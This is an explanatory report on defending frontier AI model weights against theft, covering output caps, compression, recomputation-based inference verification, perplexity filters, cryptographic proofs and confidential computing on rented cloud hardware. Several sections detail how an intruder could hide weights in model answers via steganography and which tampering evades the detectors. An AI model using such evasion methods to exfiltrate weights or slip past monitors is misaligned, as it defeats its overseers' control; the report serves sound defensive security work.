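### Making room under the cap

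A lab can lower its cap without turning customers away if it finds ways to send out less data for the same service.

#### Compressing the text

Language models are good at compressing text because they are good at predicting it. A standard method called arithmetic coding gives likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A token to which the model gave a probability of 50% takes one bit, one at 99% takes about a seventieth of a bit, and one at 0.1% takes about ten bits. If the sender and receiver have the same small model, the sender only has to transmit what that model fails to predict.

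Greenblatt's proposal is built around this method and uses two data centres. The outer one receives a user's question, gives it a number and passes it inward. The inner one, the only place with the strong model's weights, writes the answer, compresses it with a weaker model and sends the compressed answer back with the number. The outer data centre then restores the text with its own copy of the weaker model and delivers it to the user. An intruder in the outer data centre would find only the weaker model, whose theft the lab could tolerate. The question never has to be sent back out, which greatly reduces outgoing traffic because most of the tokens a model handles are in prompts.

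Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how well this works on real chatbot conversations, with the open model Mistral-7B as the shared predictor. The text shrank to 18% of its original size, and to 9% when they gave the predictor a small add-on trained on the topic of the conversation. The common compression program gzip reached only 77%. In Rinberg's post, the worst-case time to steal a one-terabyte model rises from one day to five with the first result and ten with the second. The second result is still roughly 1.5 bits per token, about 15 times Greenblatt's optimistic figure of 0.1.

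Larger savings change what the customer gets. When the researchers had the strong model rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compression, answers to competition maths problems shrank to between 3 and 4% of their original size, which Rinberg counts as about 20 days. The short answers suit someone who only needs the result, but a student may need the longer explanation.

Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, the strong model answers them, and the small model revises. Only the ten answers, which take ten bits, have to leave the protected servers. The questions don't need to be sent, because the protected servers can run the same small model to generate them. Rinberg estimates that if this always worked, the worst case would be 250 days.

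Having a small model question a large one works only some of the time, too rarely for customers who pay for the large model to accept. When Anthropic's small Haiku model asked the questions and its large Opus model answered them, Haiku corrected between 23 and 72% of the problems on easier tests that it had failed but a stronger model could solve. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. On harder tests the range was 7 to 38%. Haiku did almost as well on most of the easier tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain there came from Haiku checking its own work.

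Rinberg and colleagues suggest using the method in layers, so that the most capable models have the strictest limits and weaker models write the full answers. They concede that this may offer no extra benefit if every model above a certain size is too dangerous to let attackers steal.

Compression also requires both sides to run the small model on every answer and arrive at exactly the same probabilities. Tiny rounding differences between chips or software versions can garble everything after the first mismatch, so the lab would have to update both sides in step. Compression makes answers smaller, but this protects the weights only if the lab then lowers the cap. The researchers also warn that a thief can use the same techniques to pack more information into each bit.

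#### Keeping reasoning inside

Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning for a 1,000-token answer, keeping the reasoning on the servers cuts the outgoing text by 90%. When a model writes several answers and picks the best, a lab can also keep the rejected drafts there. The lab's own researchers are often heavy users, and Greenblatt proposes that they work in a protected zone next to the servers, so that most of their output never crosses the outer boundary.

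According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic already gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning by default, although it does this to make the models harder to imitate. Summaries help a lab stay under a cap on outgoing data only if the lab produces them inside the protected network. With summaries, customers can no longer fully check how the model reached its answer.

#### A limit for each site

If a terabyte of daily traffic is spread evenly over ten data centres, each needs a daily cap of only 100 gigabytes, and a thief who breaks into one needs ten days instead of one to steal a terabyte of weights. This helps against local failures such as a bribed administrator, but not against a flaw that all ten sites share, because the thief can take a tenth of the weights from each and still finish in a day.

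#### Producing images and speech elsewhere

A service with voice or images can reduce its outgoing data most by sending only text from the language model's servers. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating these servers from the machines that assemble the final output. Other machines with less valuable models would then turn the text into speech or pictures. At 150 words per minute, half an hour of speech is 4,500 words. As text, that is 216,000 bits, about a thousandth of the size of the audio. The six-day theft in the table above would then take more than 3,000 days.

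The separation has to include a strict limit on how much data can cross the internal connection between the two groups of machines. Separating them also rules out models that produce sound directly, which can sound more natural than a separate program reading text aloud. A lab that wants the most lifelike voice product would have to accept a much higher-bandwidth connection to the machines that hold its best weights.

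### Where caps fail

**Growing traffic** forces the lab to keep raising the limit. Google's models handled about 500 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and about a quadrillion in July, according to the reader who commented on Rinberg's post. At that pace, two months of growth would cancel the gain from the topic add-ons, which halved the size of the text.

**Smaller models** are easier to steal, and labs have good reason to build them because they are cheaper to run. A model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits takes up 100 gigabytes, so under the same cap a thief could steal it in a tenth of the time needed for a one-terabyte model. The add-ons that adapt a model to one customer's data are far smaller. Rinberg calculates that a thief could take a 100-megabyte add-on in 2.4 hours from an office that sends out a gigabyte a day. Caps therefore protect the largest models best, and these are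 usually the ones that matter most.

An intruder who controls the servers may not need to move the weights, because they can run the model where it is, without its safeguards and at the lab's expense. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, since the misuse ends when the lab finds the intruder and shuts them out.

He also suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues tested a version of this and found that a capable attacker could get around it. They had more success with hidden marks in the weights that record the time and place of each copy. A mark took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, although they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A lab could use these marks to identify which site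 its weights leaked from, but they would not prevent the theft.

**Theft on physical media** bypasses the cap, because a drive that fits in a pocket can hold a whole model. Greenblatt proposes a building with thick walls, shielding against radio signals and a single entrance where guards search everyone who leaves. Inside, staff would work in groups of five and watch one another. He would consider it a big win if physical theft were the only way left to steal the weights. Against most criminals it would be, because stealing in person carries a risk of arrest that hacking from abroad usually doesn't. It would help less against the strongest states, which can also send people in. A lab would also struggle to impose such rules in a rented building.

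## Checking that outgoing answers really came from the model

An egress cap has to leave room for answers, and a popular model may send out a terabyte of them a day. An intruder who controls an inference server can hide stolen data in those answers, a practice called steganography. At many points in a text, several next words would work equally well, and the server can use a secret code to choose among them. The answer still reads normally, so neither the customer nor a device that counts bytes would notice.

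Inference verification is a defence against thieves who hide stolen weights in the model's outgoing answers. The lab recomputes a sample of its answers on a separate, trusted machine and checks that the model would have written the same words. A thief can still hide some data in the answers, but much less.

### Why it isn't enough to look for strange text

A simpler check is to look for output that doesn't resemble language. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and weights written out as text would have very high perplexity. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed running a small model over all outgoing data and blocking or flagging anything with high perplexity. The small model uses almost no compute compared with the large one. If only a gigabyte a day got past the filter, an attacker would need 2,000 days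 to extract a two-terabyte model.

Readers objected that an attacker who controls the choice of words can hide data in text with low perplexity. One added that any text a small model can predict well can also be compressed with that model, so the lab would do better to compress its output and lower the cap, which is a hard limit. The replies were that a filter still helps against an attacker who controls only some of the machines, and that a lab can use both methods. The filter is therefore a reasonable first defence against careless thieves, but a poor one against a state.

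The filter only tests whether a text is plausible, and a prompt has a vast number of plausible answers. Very few answers pass recomputation, because it tests whether this model should have given that answer to this prompt with these random numbers.

### How the check works

For each position in an answer, the model gives every possible token a probability, and a program called the sampler picks one using a random number. Suppose the next token is "mat" with 60% probability, "rug" with 30% and "floor" with 10%. In one common method, the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1. It picks "mat" if the number is below 0.6, "rug" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "floor" if it is higher.

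The software computes these random-looking numbers from a starting value, the seed, so anyone with the seed, the prompt and the model can work out which token the sampler should have picked. If the draw was 0.45, the answer should contain "mat". "Rug" would read just as well there, but it would suggest that something interfered.

Rinberg and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. The server that passes messages between users and the model records every prompt, answer and seed, with the version of the model and its software.
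2. A random process that the attacker can neither predict nor influence selects some of these records.
3. An isolated verification server, which has its own trusted copy of the model, reads the prompt and answer together and computes the probabilities at every position.
4. It applies the recorded seed and scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it.
5. Tokens with a good score count as safe. A token with a poor score counts as suspicious if it was among the model's top few candidates, and as dangerous if it was not.
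6. The lab combines the scores by user, by machine or over time. When they look wrong, it can block the answer and generate a new one, slow down the account, or isolate the server and investigate.

Recomputing an answer is more efficient than generating it because the verification server already has the whole text and can process all positions in a single pass, just as a model reads a prompt. Rinberg and colleagues put the gain in throughput at 3 to 10 times. The server also checks each token in the context of the words that were actually sent, so an early mismatch doesn't affect the checks on later tokens.

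### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order an accelerator uses may depend on the number of requests in the batch, and it varies between chips. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can grow by sending a token to a different part of the model.

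Most of these differences have no effect on the text. If the probability of "mat" comes out at 59.9% instead of 60%, a draw of 0.45 still gives "mat", but a draw of 0.5995 now gives "rug". *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly on recomputation, and that where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. Small differences can still add up over a long text. *DiFR* cites Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts even though the model always took its most probable token.

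Much of the noise seems to come from busy shared servers. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5% of the points in the text. With a small Llama model on their own machines, the answers branched at 0.2%. Noise helps a thief hide because the more that honest runs differ from each other, the more tampering a checker has to tolerate.

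### How much a thief could still get out

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They counted how many different tokens the checker would have accepted at each position, rather than trying particular attacks. A thief can convey nothing where the checker would accept only one token, and at most one bit where it would accept two. Adding up these limits gives a ceiling that holds for every attack on this channel.

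For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the upper limit on stolen data was under 0.5% of what the channel could otherwise carry. If a terabyte of text goes out per day, a thief could take at most 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 days in the worst case, instead of one day.

This is slightly longer than the 180 days the thief in the previous section's example would need to get an equally good model elsewhere. On these numbers, verification moves the theft from the fast regime to the slow one.

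The margin is thin, though. The 0.5% is a share of the traffic, so if a service sends out ten terabytes a day, the time needed to steal the weights would fall back to 20 days. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the weights can't be compressed. If compression lets a thief send only a tenth to a hundredth of the data, as the experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest, the 200 days shrink to between 2 and 20. In the defender's favour, the ceiling assumes that the thief's partner outside can reproduce the model's probabilities, which would usually be hard.

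Compressing the answers also lengthens the time needed to steal the weights, but its benefit doesn't multiply with that of verification. A token can carry about 16 bits, so an attacker whom verification limits to half a percent of that can leak 0.08 bits per token, no matter how much the lab compresses the text.

The paper gives two different false-alarm rates, 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the charts show the rate in percent. The rate applies to each token, so an honest answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm at 0.01%, and is almost certain to have one at 1%. Even at the lower rate, no security team could investigate every flagged token.

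### Telling a patient thief from noise

Rinberg and colleagues leave open how a lab should combine the scores. A thief who changes each answer only slightly may never stand out in any single answer, but if the lab keeps testing until something looks odd, honest traffic will eventually set off the alarm too. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) offers a test that a lab can check after every answer, indefinitely, with a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

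The test resembles a gambler's purse. It starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by some factor. What counts is whether the answer contains a mismatch at a point where the expected token was clearly ahead, since rounding errors mostly flip near-ties. The lab first measures how often honest answers do this. If the rate is at most 10%, for example, the factors could be:

- with such a mismatch: × 2.8
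- without one: × 0.8
- average over honest answers: 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

On honest traffic the purse therefore doesn't grow on average. Someone who enters a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding $200, no matter how long they play. The alarm sounds when the purse reaches $200, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%. The method allows another 0.5% for bad luck in measuring the honest rate, bringing the limit to 1%. If tampering raised the share of answers with such mismatches from 10% to 30%, the purse would reach $200 after about 35 answers. The real test adjusts its factors as it goes and averages seven versions, each of which defines "clearly ahead" differently.

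The 1% chance of a false alarm applies to each stream of answers, so a lab that monitored 10,000 servers separately could expect up to 100 false alarms.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four models, using 1,000 resampled streams of 250 answers each. They distinguished attackers who can see the seed from those who cannot. The last column covers three leak rates, from the slowest to the fastest:

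| Model | Design | Honest tokens that fail to match | Answers until alarm, attacker without seed (median) | Streams caught, attacker with seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Uses all weights | 0.40% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Uses all weights | 0.55% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

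The test caught every stream from an attacker without the seed and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, a second rule used the scores of Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. It flagged at least 98% of honest streams and missed every attacker without the seed. This is the crudest way to use those scores, but it shows how much detection depends on combining them well.

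An attacker with the seed can restrict the tampering to near-ties, where it looks like rounding error. This nearly always worked on the two mixture-of-experts models, because their honest runs were noisier. That is worrying because many of the largest models use the same design, although Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

The leaks that went undetected carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token and 500 billion tokens a day, a thief would get about 1.9 gigabytes daily and need about 530 days to steal a terabyte without compressing the weights. The lab can also try to keep the seed off the inference server by running the sampler on a separate machine. But the two machines would have to communicate for every token, and the researchers don't assume that the seed would stay secret once an intruder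 controlled the whole server.

### What it costs in service

Checking a random sample takes little computing power because the number of answers a lab has to check barely depends on how many it sends. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of answers are tampered with, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 checks have the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends a terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages, so 12,460 checks would cover 0.0025% of them. Evidence from a single answer is weak, and a lab facing slower leaks would want many more checks. But even recomputing one answer in a hundred would take less than 1% of the computing power used for serving.

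Checking everything is much more expensive, since the verification server has to read the prompts again as well. Suppose a token costs a fifth as much to read as to write:

- original request, 9,000 tokens read and 1,000 written: 9,000 × 0.2 + 1,000 = 2,800 units
- check, 10,000 tokens read: 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 units

The check then adds 71% to the cost of the request. With a prompt of only 1,000 tokens, it would add 33%.

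A lab needs to check every answer only if it wants to stop bad ones before they leave. Holding answers for checking also delays them. Chatbots show answers word by word, so users can start reading almost at once. With this check, they would have to wait until the model had finished and the check was done. The delay would matter less for agents, because a program usually has to wait for the complete answer anyway. When the theft takes months, detecting a bad answer an hour later is soon enough, so checking a sample of answers after they are sent looks better for protecting weights.

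The constraints on software may be the biggest drawback. The verification server has to closely imitate the serving software, which engineers change all the time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say a lab may have to measure the honest rate again whenever the serving software or the mix of prompts changes, and must do so when it is sure no intruder is present. The check also depends on the reference model. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* describes a token check against a full-precision model that wrongly flagged honest servers running weights rounded to 4 bits.

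Speculative decoding also makes answers harder to check. In this common technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, which often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, so more than one token can be legitimate at the same position, which gives a thief more room to hide stolen data in the output. The lab would have to use a stricter version or recompute the small model's work as well.

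Labs could instead remove the noise by making the chips add in the same order every time. The price depends on the method:

- *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in throughput when just one of eleven requests on a server needed identical results.
- *CoRun* (2026) controls how the server groups its work and gets 15 to 324% more throughput than the usual approach to identical results.
- *Vosti* (2026) reports that the special modes for this purpose in vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs, still produce mismatches.

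*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a method in which the server runs at full speed and the checker reproduces its rounding errors exactly, even on a different Nvidia chip. The checker needs the right records of the original run, and the method fails if the serving software uses certain operations whose order is unpredictable. This is the most promising of these ideas because, if it works in a large commercial fleet, a thief would have almost no numerical noise in which to hide stolen data.

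The remaining drawback is that the lab has to store users' prompts and answers until it has checked them, and some customers pay for a promise that it stores nothing. Software can do the routine checks without anyone reading the text, but a person would probably have to read it to investigate an alarm. If the lab exempted sensitive customers, a thief could send weights out through the unchecked answers. A better compromise might be to check a sample of these customers' answers immediately and then delete the text.

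The same check also finds ordinary faults, so a company that doubts anyone will steal its weights through its chatbot still has a reason to want it. Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens when a server was running a model rounded to 4 bits. They also mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

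### Who checks the checker

Recomputation fails if the intruder also controls the verification server, the records or the choice of samples. The verification server also holds the weights, so the lab has another copy to guard. This copy is easier to guard because the server has no customers, can work slowly and needs to send out little more than its verdicts, which lets the lab tightly limit its outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having an independent team run the server, or using software from before the break-in. An insider with access to both the serving and verification systems, or a flaw they share, could still defeat the check.

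Cryptographic proofs would remove much of the need for this trust. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains how a company can commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each response. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier needs no copy of the weights and learns nothing about them.

Such proofs have become much faster. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 803 seconds for each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic open-sourced FlashProve in November 2026, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*, FlashProve handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia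 H100.

FlashProve still takes far too much computation for general service. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as reading the text once, which is all that recomputation, the check it would replace, requires. Song's own system keeps the total computation below that of serving by proving only about 1% of responses.

The existing proofs are also poorly suited to catching hidden data. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check the sampling, which is where a thief would hide the data. Song's system is meant to expose companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, and at its default settings it tolerates wrong tokens in just under half of an answer. Solberg's system proves every token, but a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens through the model. It also requires the lab to serve a version of the model that uses only whole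 numbers. In one test, that version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86% of positions. The system isn't zero-knowledge either, and Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 20,000 of its proofs could recover a closed model's weights.

### What still gets through

The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also ran one request at a time, whereas a commercial server batches many together, which is a main source of noise. Rinberg and colleagues found that the check became slightly weaker as prompts grew from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, and they left open whether an attacker could find prompts that produce unusually many near-ties. The leading labs could measure all this on their own models. Until they publish results, the 200-fold slowdown is best treated as a result for small models under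 favourable conditions.

Verification checks only the words of the answers. A server can also leak information through the timing of its messages, and a thief may be able to reach the weights through an engineer's account or a backup. Rinberg and colleagues therefore recommend verification alongside other defences, such as sending replies at a steady pace and not letting users choose seeds. The restriction on seeds would inconvenience some developers, who set them to make their tests repeatable.

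Slowing a leak protects only large secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker could extract a 256-bit encryption key in about nine answers of 1,000 tokens. If the attacker already has a backup of the weights encrypted with that key, the key gives them the weights, so a lab should keep such keys off its inference servers.

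## Protecting weights on machines that belong to someone else

A lab that wants to cap its outgoing data or recompute its answers needs control over the servers and the network around them, but another company often owns both. OpenAI and Anthropic serve many of their customers from data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### Why labs serve through cloud companies

Labs need more machines than they can build themselves, and their customers often prefer to buy from a cloud company. A large business has usually already put its cloud provider through legal and security reviews, which a new supplier would still have to go through. Microsoft says that most companies' AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data rather than the quality of the model. Many businesses have also committed to spending a set amount on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and Tech Wire Asia (2026)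 reports that eligible customers can count their use of Anthropic's Claude models towards that commitment.

Some customers also need their data to stay in a particular region, so a lab that wants their business has to put a copy of its weights there, even if that is in another country. Azure customers can have Claude requests processed worldwide or only in the United States, but not only in Europe. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user whose client, a big Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Azure because of such concerns.

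By the end of 2026, both labs had arrangements with all three big cloud companies:

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models available through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, since mid-2026 | ChatGPT has used Google Cloud since 2025; sales of the models to Google's customers announced in October 2026 | Long-standing partner, whose exclusive licence ended in 2026 |
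| Anthropic | Trains and serves models on Amazon's own chips | Trains and serves models on Google's own chips | Some models on Azure machines since June 2026 |

OpenAI's deal with Google came less than six months after Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology ended, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese site ifeng. OpenAI presented the deal partly as a way to reach regulated industries, which need control over who can see their data. On December 1, OpenAI (2026) said its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* that Amazon doesn't intend to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

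A model developer can rent machines and still operate the service that runs on them. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* explains that Anthropic itself runs the inference on Azure, so Microsoft supplies the machines but not the service. Customers can also buy Claude through Microsoft and have it run on what Anthropic calls its own infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure machines. The strongest models, Fable and Mythos, are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. This keeps the most valuable weights away from one host, though Anthropic doesn't give security as the reason or say who owns the machines in its infrastructure.

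### What a host adds to the risk

Every host has technicians who replace parts, administrators who can restart or reconfigure machines, and executives who can give them orders. The lab didn't hire any of these people and usually can't vet them. The host also buys servers, network equipment and software from its own suppliers, and someone could tamper with these before they arrive. A government with legal power over the host or its building may be able to demand access, perhaps with an order that forbids the host from telling the lab.

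Amazon, Google and Microsoft host other labs' models but also develop their own, so a rival's weights would be useful to them. They would lose a great deal if they were caught stealing from a customer, so theft by the host is less likely than theft by a bribed technician, but a lab can't rule it out by looking at the host's normal business practices.

Each additional host that stores a lab's weights gives thieves another place to steal them. If one cloud company has excellent security and another has mediocre security, a thief will target the second, and the first company's security will do little to protect the weights. Caps on outgoing data are also less effective in a rented building. The host owns the cables and switches that would enforce them, so the caps may stop an outside hacker but won't stop the host from taking the weights.

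### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to let a lab use a machine without trusting its owner. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a design for AI models. The design assumes the attacker controls everything outside a small protected area of the machine, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware prevents other programs, including the operating system, from reading this area's memory.

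The weights reach the protected area as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with the cloud company. Without the key, a copy of this file is useless.
2. The host starts a server and loads an inference program into the protected area. The hardware measures the software as it starts, which means that it computes a short fingerprint from the code. If anyone changes a single character of the program, the fingerprint changes.
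3. The program creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key never leaves the protected area.
4. The hardware produces an attestation, a statement that contains the fingerprints and the public key, and signs it with a secret key of its own.
5. The program sends the attestation to a key service, which holds the key to the weights. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
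6. If everything matches, the service locks the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it back. The host relays this message but can't open it.
7. The program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

If the host swaps in a program that copies the weights to a disk, the fingerprint no longer matches and the key service does not send the key. The inference program contains no secrets, so the lab can let the host and even its customers inspect the code. They can then compile it themselves and check that they get the same fingerprint.

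The main processor only organises the work. The accelerators hold the weights while the model runs, so they need protection too. Some accelerators have their own protected environment. They receive encrypted weights, decrypt them internally and turn off debugging features that could expose their memory. With other accelerators, the lab can only attach the chip to the main processor's protected environment and block other programs from using the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted between the main processor and the accelerator.

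The protection also depends on where the key service runs:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Easy to set up, with ready-made support for attestation | The host could bypass the rules, and a thief who takes over the lab's administrator account could rewrite them |
| A machine that the lab controls | The host can't change the rules | The lab has to build a secure key service and connect to it over an outside network |
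| Inside the protected area itself | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Hard to build, because some protected areas can't store anything permanently |

Only the last option meets RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5, but it is also the most awkward to run. If the protected area keeps its key only in working memory, the key is lost when the machine restarts, so a machine holding the key has to stay on at all times. The easy option gives the host a way to reach the key, which defeats much of the purpose of using confidential computing on a rented machine.

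### Who still has to be trusted

If all of this works, the lab no longer has to trust the host's administrators, its operating system, its storage or its other customers. A hacker who takes over the host's management software gets no closer to the weights than the host's own employees can. The host can still switch the machines off, but that interrupts the service without exposing the weights.

The lab still has to trust the company that made the chips. If the manufacturer's signing keys leak, a thief can forge attestations, and the key service will release the decryption key to a fake machine. A flaw in the chip's design, or one planted at a supplier, could expose the protected area directly. The lab also has to trust the computers on which it builds its inference program, since malicious code added there would be included in the approved version and get a valid fingerprint.

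Anyone who can edit the key service's list of approved software can in effect decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend recording every use of the key, and for especially risky models they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. That would be practical for a model that runs on a few stable machines, but a large deployment that adds and restarts servers all day would need the key service online almost constantly.

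An attestation also shows only what software the machine started. If a malicious prompt later exploits a flaw in that software, the attacker is inside the protected area with the weights. Inference programs rely on large outside libraries such as PyTorch, any of which could contain such a flaw. Confidential computing protects the weights much better from the host than from the lab's own mistakes, so the lab still needs to limit what the servers can send out.

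### Speed, chips and updates

Confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20% to inference latency, according to measurements cited by Jain and colleagues. If every token takes that much longer, a lab with 100,000 accelerators needs another 10,000 to 20,000 to serve the same customers. If each server has eight accelerators and holds one copy of a one-terabyte model, that means 1,250 to 2,500 more copies of the weights. Confidential computing is probably still worthwhile, since protected copies are much harder to steal, but the extra machines are a serious burden for a lab that already struggles to find enough. Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without this protection.

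Support also varies from chip to chip. A blogger who surveyed the public documentation in early 2026, elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, found that only Nvidia's accelerators had a protected environment built in:

| Accelerator | Protection in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Built in; shipped in 2023 and generally available since 2024 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Built in, and also encrypts traffic between accelerators |
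| AMD Instinct | Attached to the main processor's protected area |
| Google TPU | Secure start-up on the newest version, but no encryption of the chip's memory |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Strong isolation of the server, but nothing equivalent to Nvidia's protection on the chip |

The gap matters most for Anthropic, which uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. It could keep its most sensitive models on Nvidia hardware, but it would then have fewer machines to serve them and less leverage to negotiate prices. A Google representative told elsiejang1 that the company might plan to add the feature to TPUs if demand grew, so large customers like Anthropic may be able to get it added sooner.

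A model that spans many machines needs protection on all of them, because any unprotected server can expose its share of the weights. According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia's protection covers the connections within a rack of up to 72 accelerators, but not the ordinary network between racks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, lists the lack of a common format for attestations among the field's unsolved problems. Without one, a lab with three hosts and several kinds of chip has to write and check a separate verification procedure for each combination.

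Updates cause more daily trouble than any of this. When engineers change the inference program, its fingerprint changes, so the key service will refuse the new version until someone approves it. A careful lab would inspect the code, have two parties build it independently, compare the results and only then add the new fingerprint to the approved list. It also has to remove the old fingerprint, because if the old version has a known flaw, an attacker who controls the host can start that version, pass the check and break in through the flaw. During a gradual rollout, however, the lab needs to keep both fingerprints on the list, or servers that restart before they are updated can't load the model.

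Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a well-designed program could serve many different models without frequent changes. However, labs keep changing their inference software to get more tokens out of each chip, which limits how much this would help. A reasonable compromise is to put as little as possible in the protected area, so that changes to the gateway, accounts and billing don't need approval. The code that makes the model fast has to stay inside because it works directly on the weights.

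Engineers also lose some of their usual tools, because the features that help them find out why a server is slow are often ones a thief would use to read its memory. Gekker and colleagues report that companies lack monitoring tools for protected systems and don't know how to investigate an incident without looking inside them.

Labs can also sell confidential computing as a privacy feature, since the same hardware can hide prompts and answers from the host. Some customers with sensitive data have begun to require this. But if a prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the protected area, the lab's safety filters have to run there too, which adds code to inspect. Checking answers by recomputing them requires the full text, so the lab would also need a protected place to do that.

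### When the attacker is in the building

Protected environments are much weaker against someone who can open the server. Nvidia's chips hold the weights unencrypted in memory, so an attacker who bypasses the access controls can read them. RAND requires protection against physical attacks at SL4, but elsiejang1 notes that RAND found no such protection in the accelerators available in 2024. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published physical attacks that broke the protected environments of current server chips. Manufacturers commonly treat such attacks as outside what their products are designed to stop.

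Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a manufacturer, because most customers mainly worry about hackers and careless administrators, and sealing a powerful, hot chip against someone with laboratory equipment is difficult. But a lab that rents its machines most needs protection from the people with physical access to them. It is left relying on locks, cameras and staff rules that the host controls.

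This matters most in foreign data centres. Since July 2025, American policy has encouraged companies to export complete packages of chips, data centres and models to allied countries. As elsiejang1 points out, local employees or operators may come under pressure from their own government. A bribed technician has to work quickly and avoid the cameras, but a government that controls the site can take a server to a laboratory and keep it for months. If the first attempt fails, it can try again with another machine.

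Confidential computing would still help abroad against remote hackers and ordinary staff, but a lab shouldn't rely on it to protect its best weights in a country whose government might want them. Faster answers are a poor reason to put them there, though rules on where data may go are a better one. Under such rules, a lab could offer weaker models locally and keep its strongest ones in a few trusted countries, but it would lose customers like the Dutch bank if they insisted on the best model.

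### Scrambling the memory

Jain and colleagues assumed that an attacker may copy an accelerator's memory, and designed CloakLM to make the copy useless. Inference software normally stores the weights in long unbroken stretches, in the order the model uses them, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each piece belongs. CloakLM breaks the weights into small pages and scatters them at random. The server keeps a map of the pages, so the model runs as before, but a thief without the map would have to put a huge number of pages back in order.

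It also loads the model's parts in random order and fills the idle capacity of the link between the main processor and the accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over that link.

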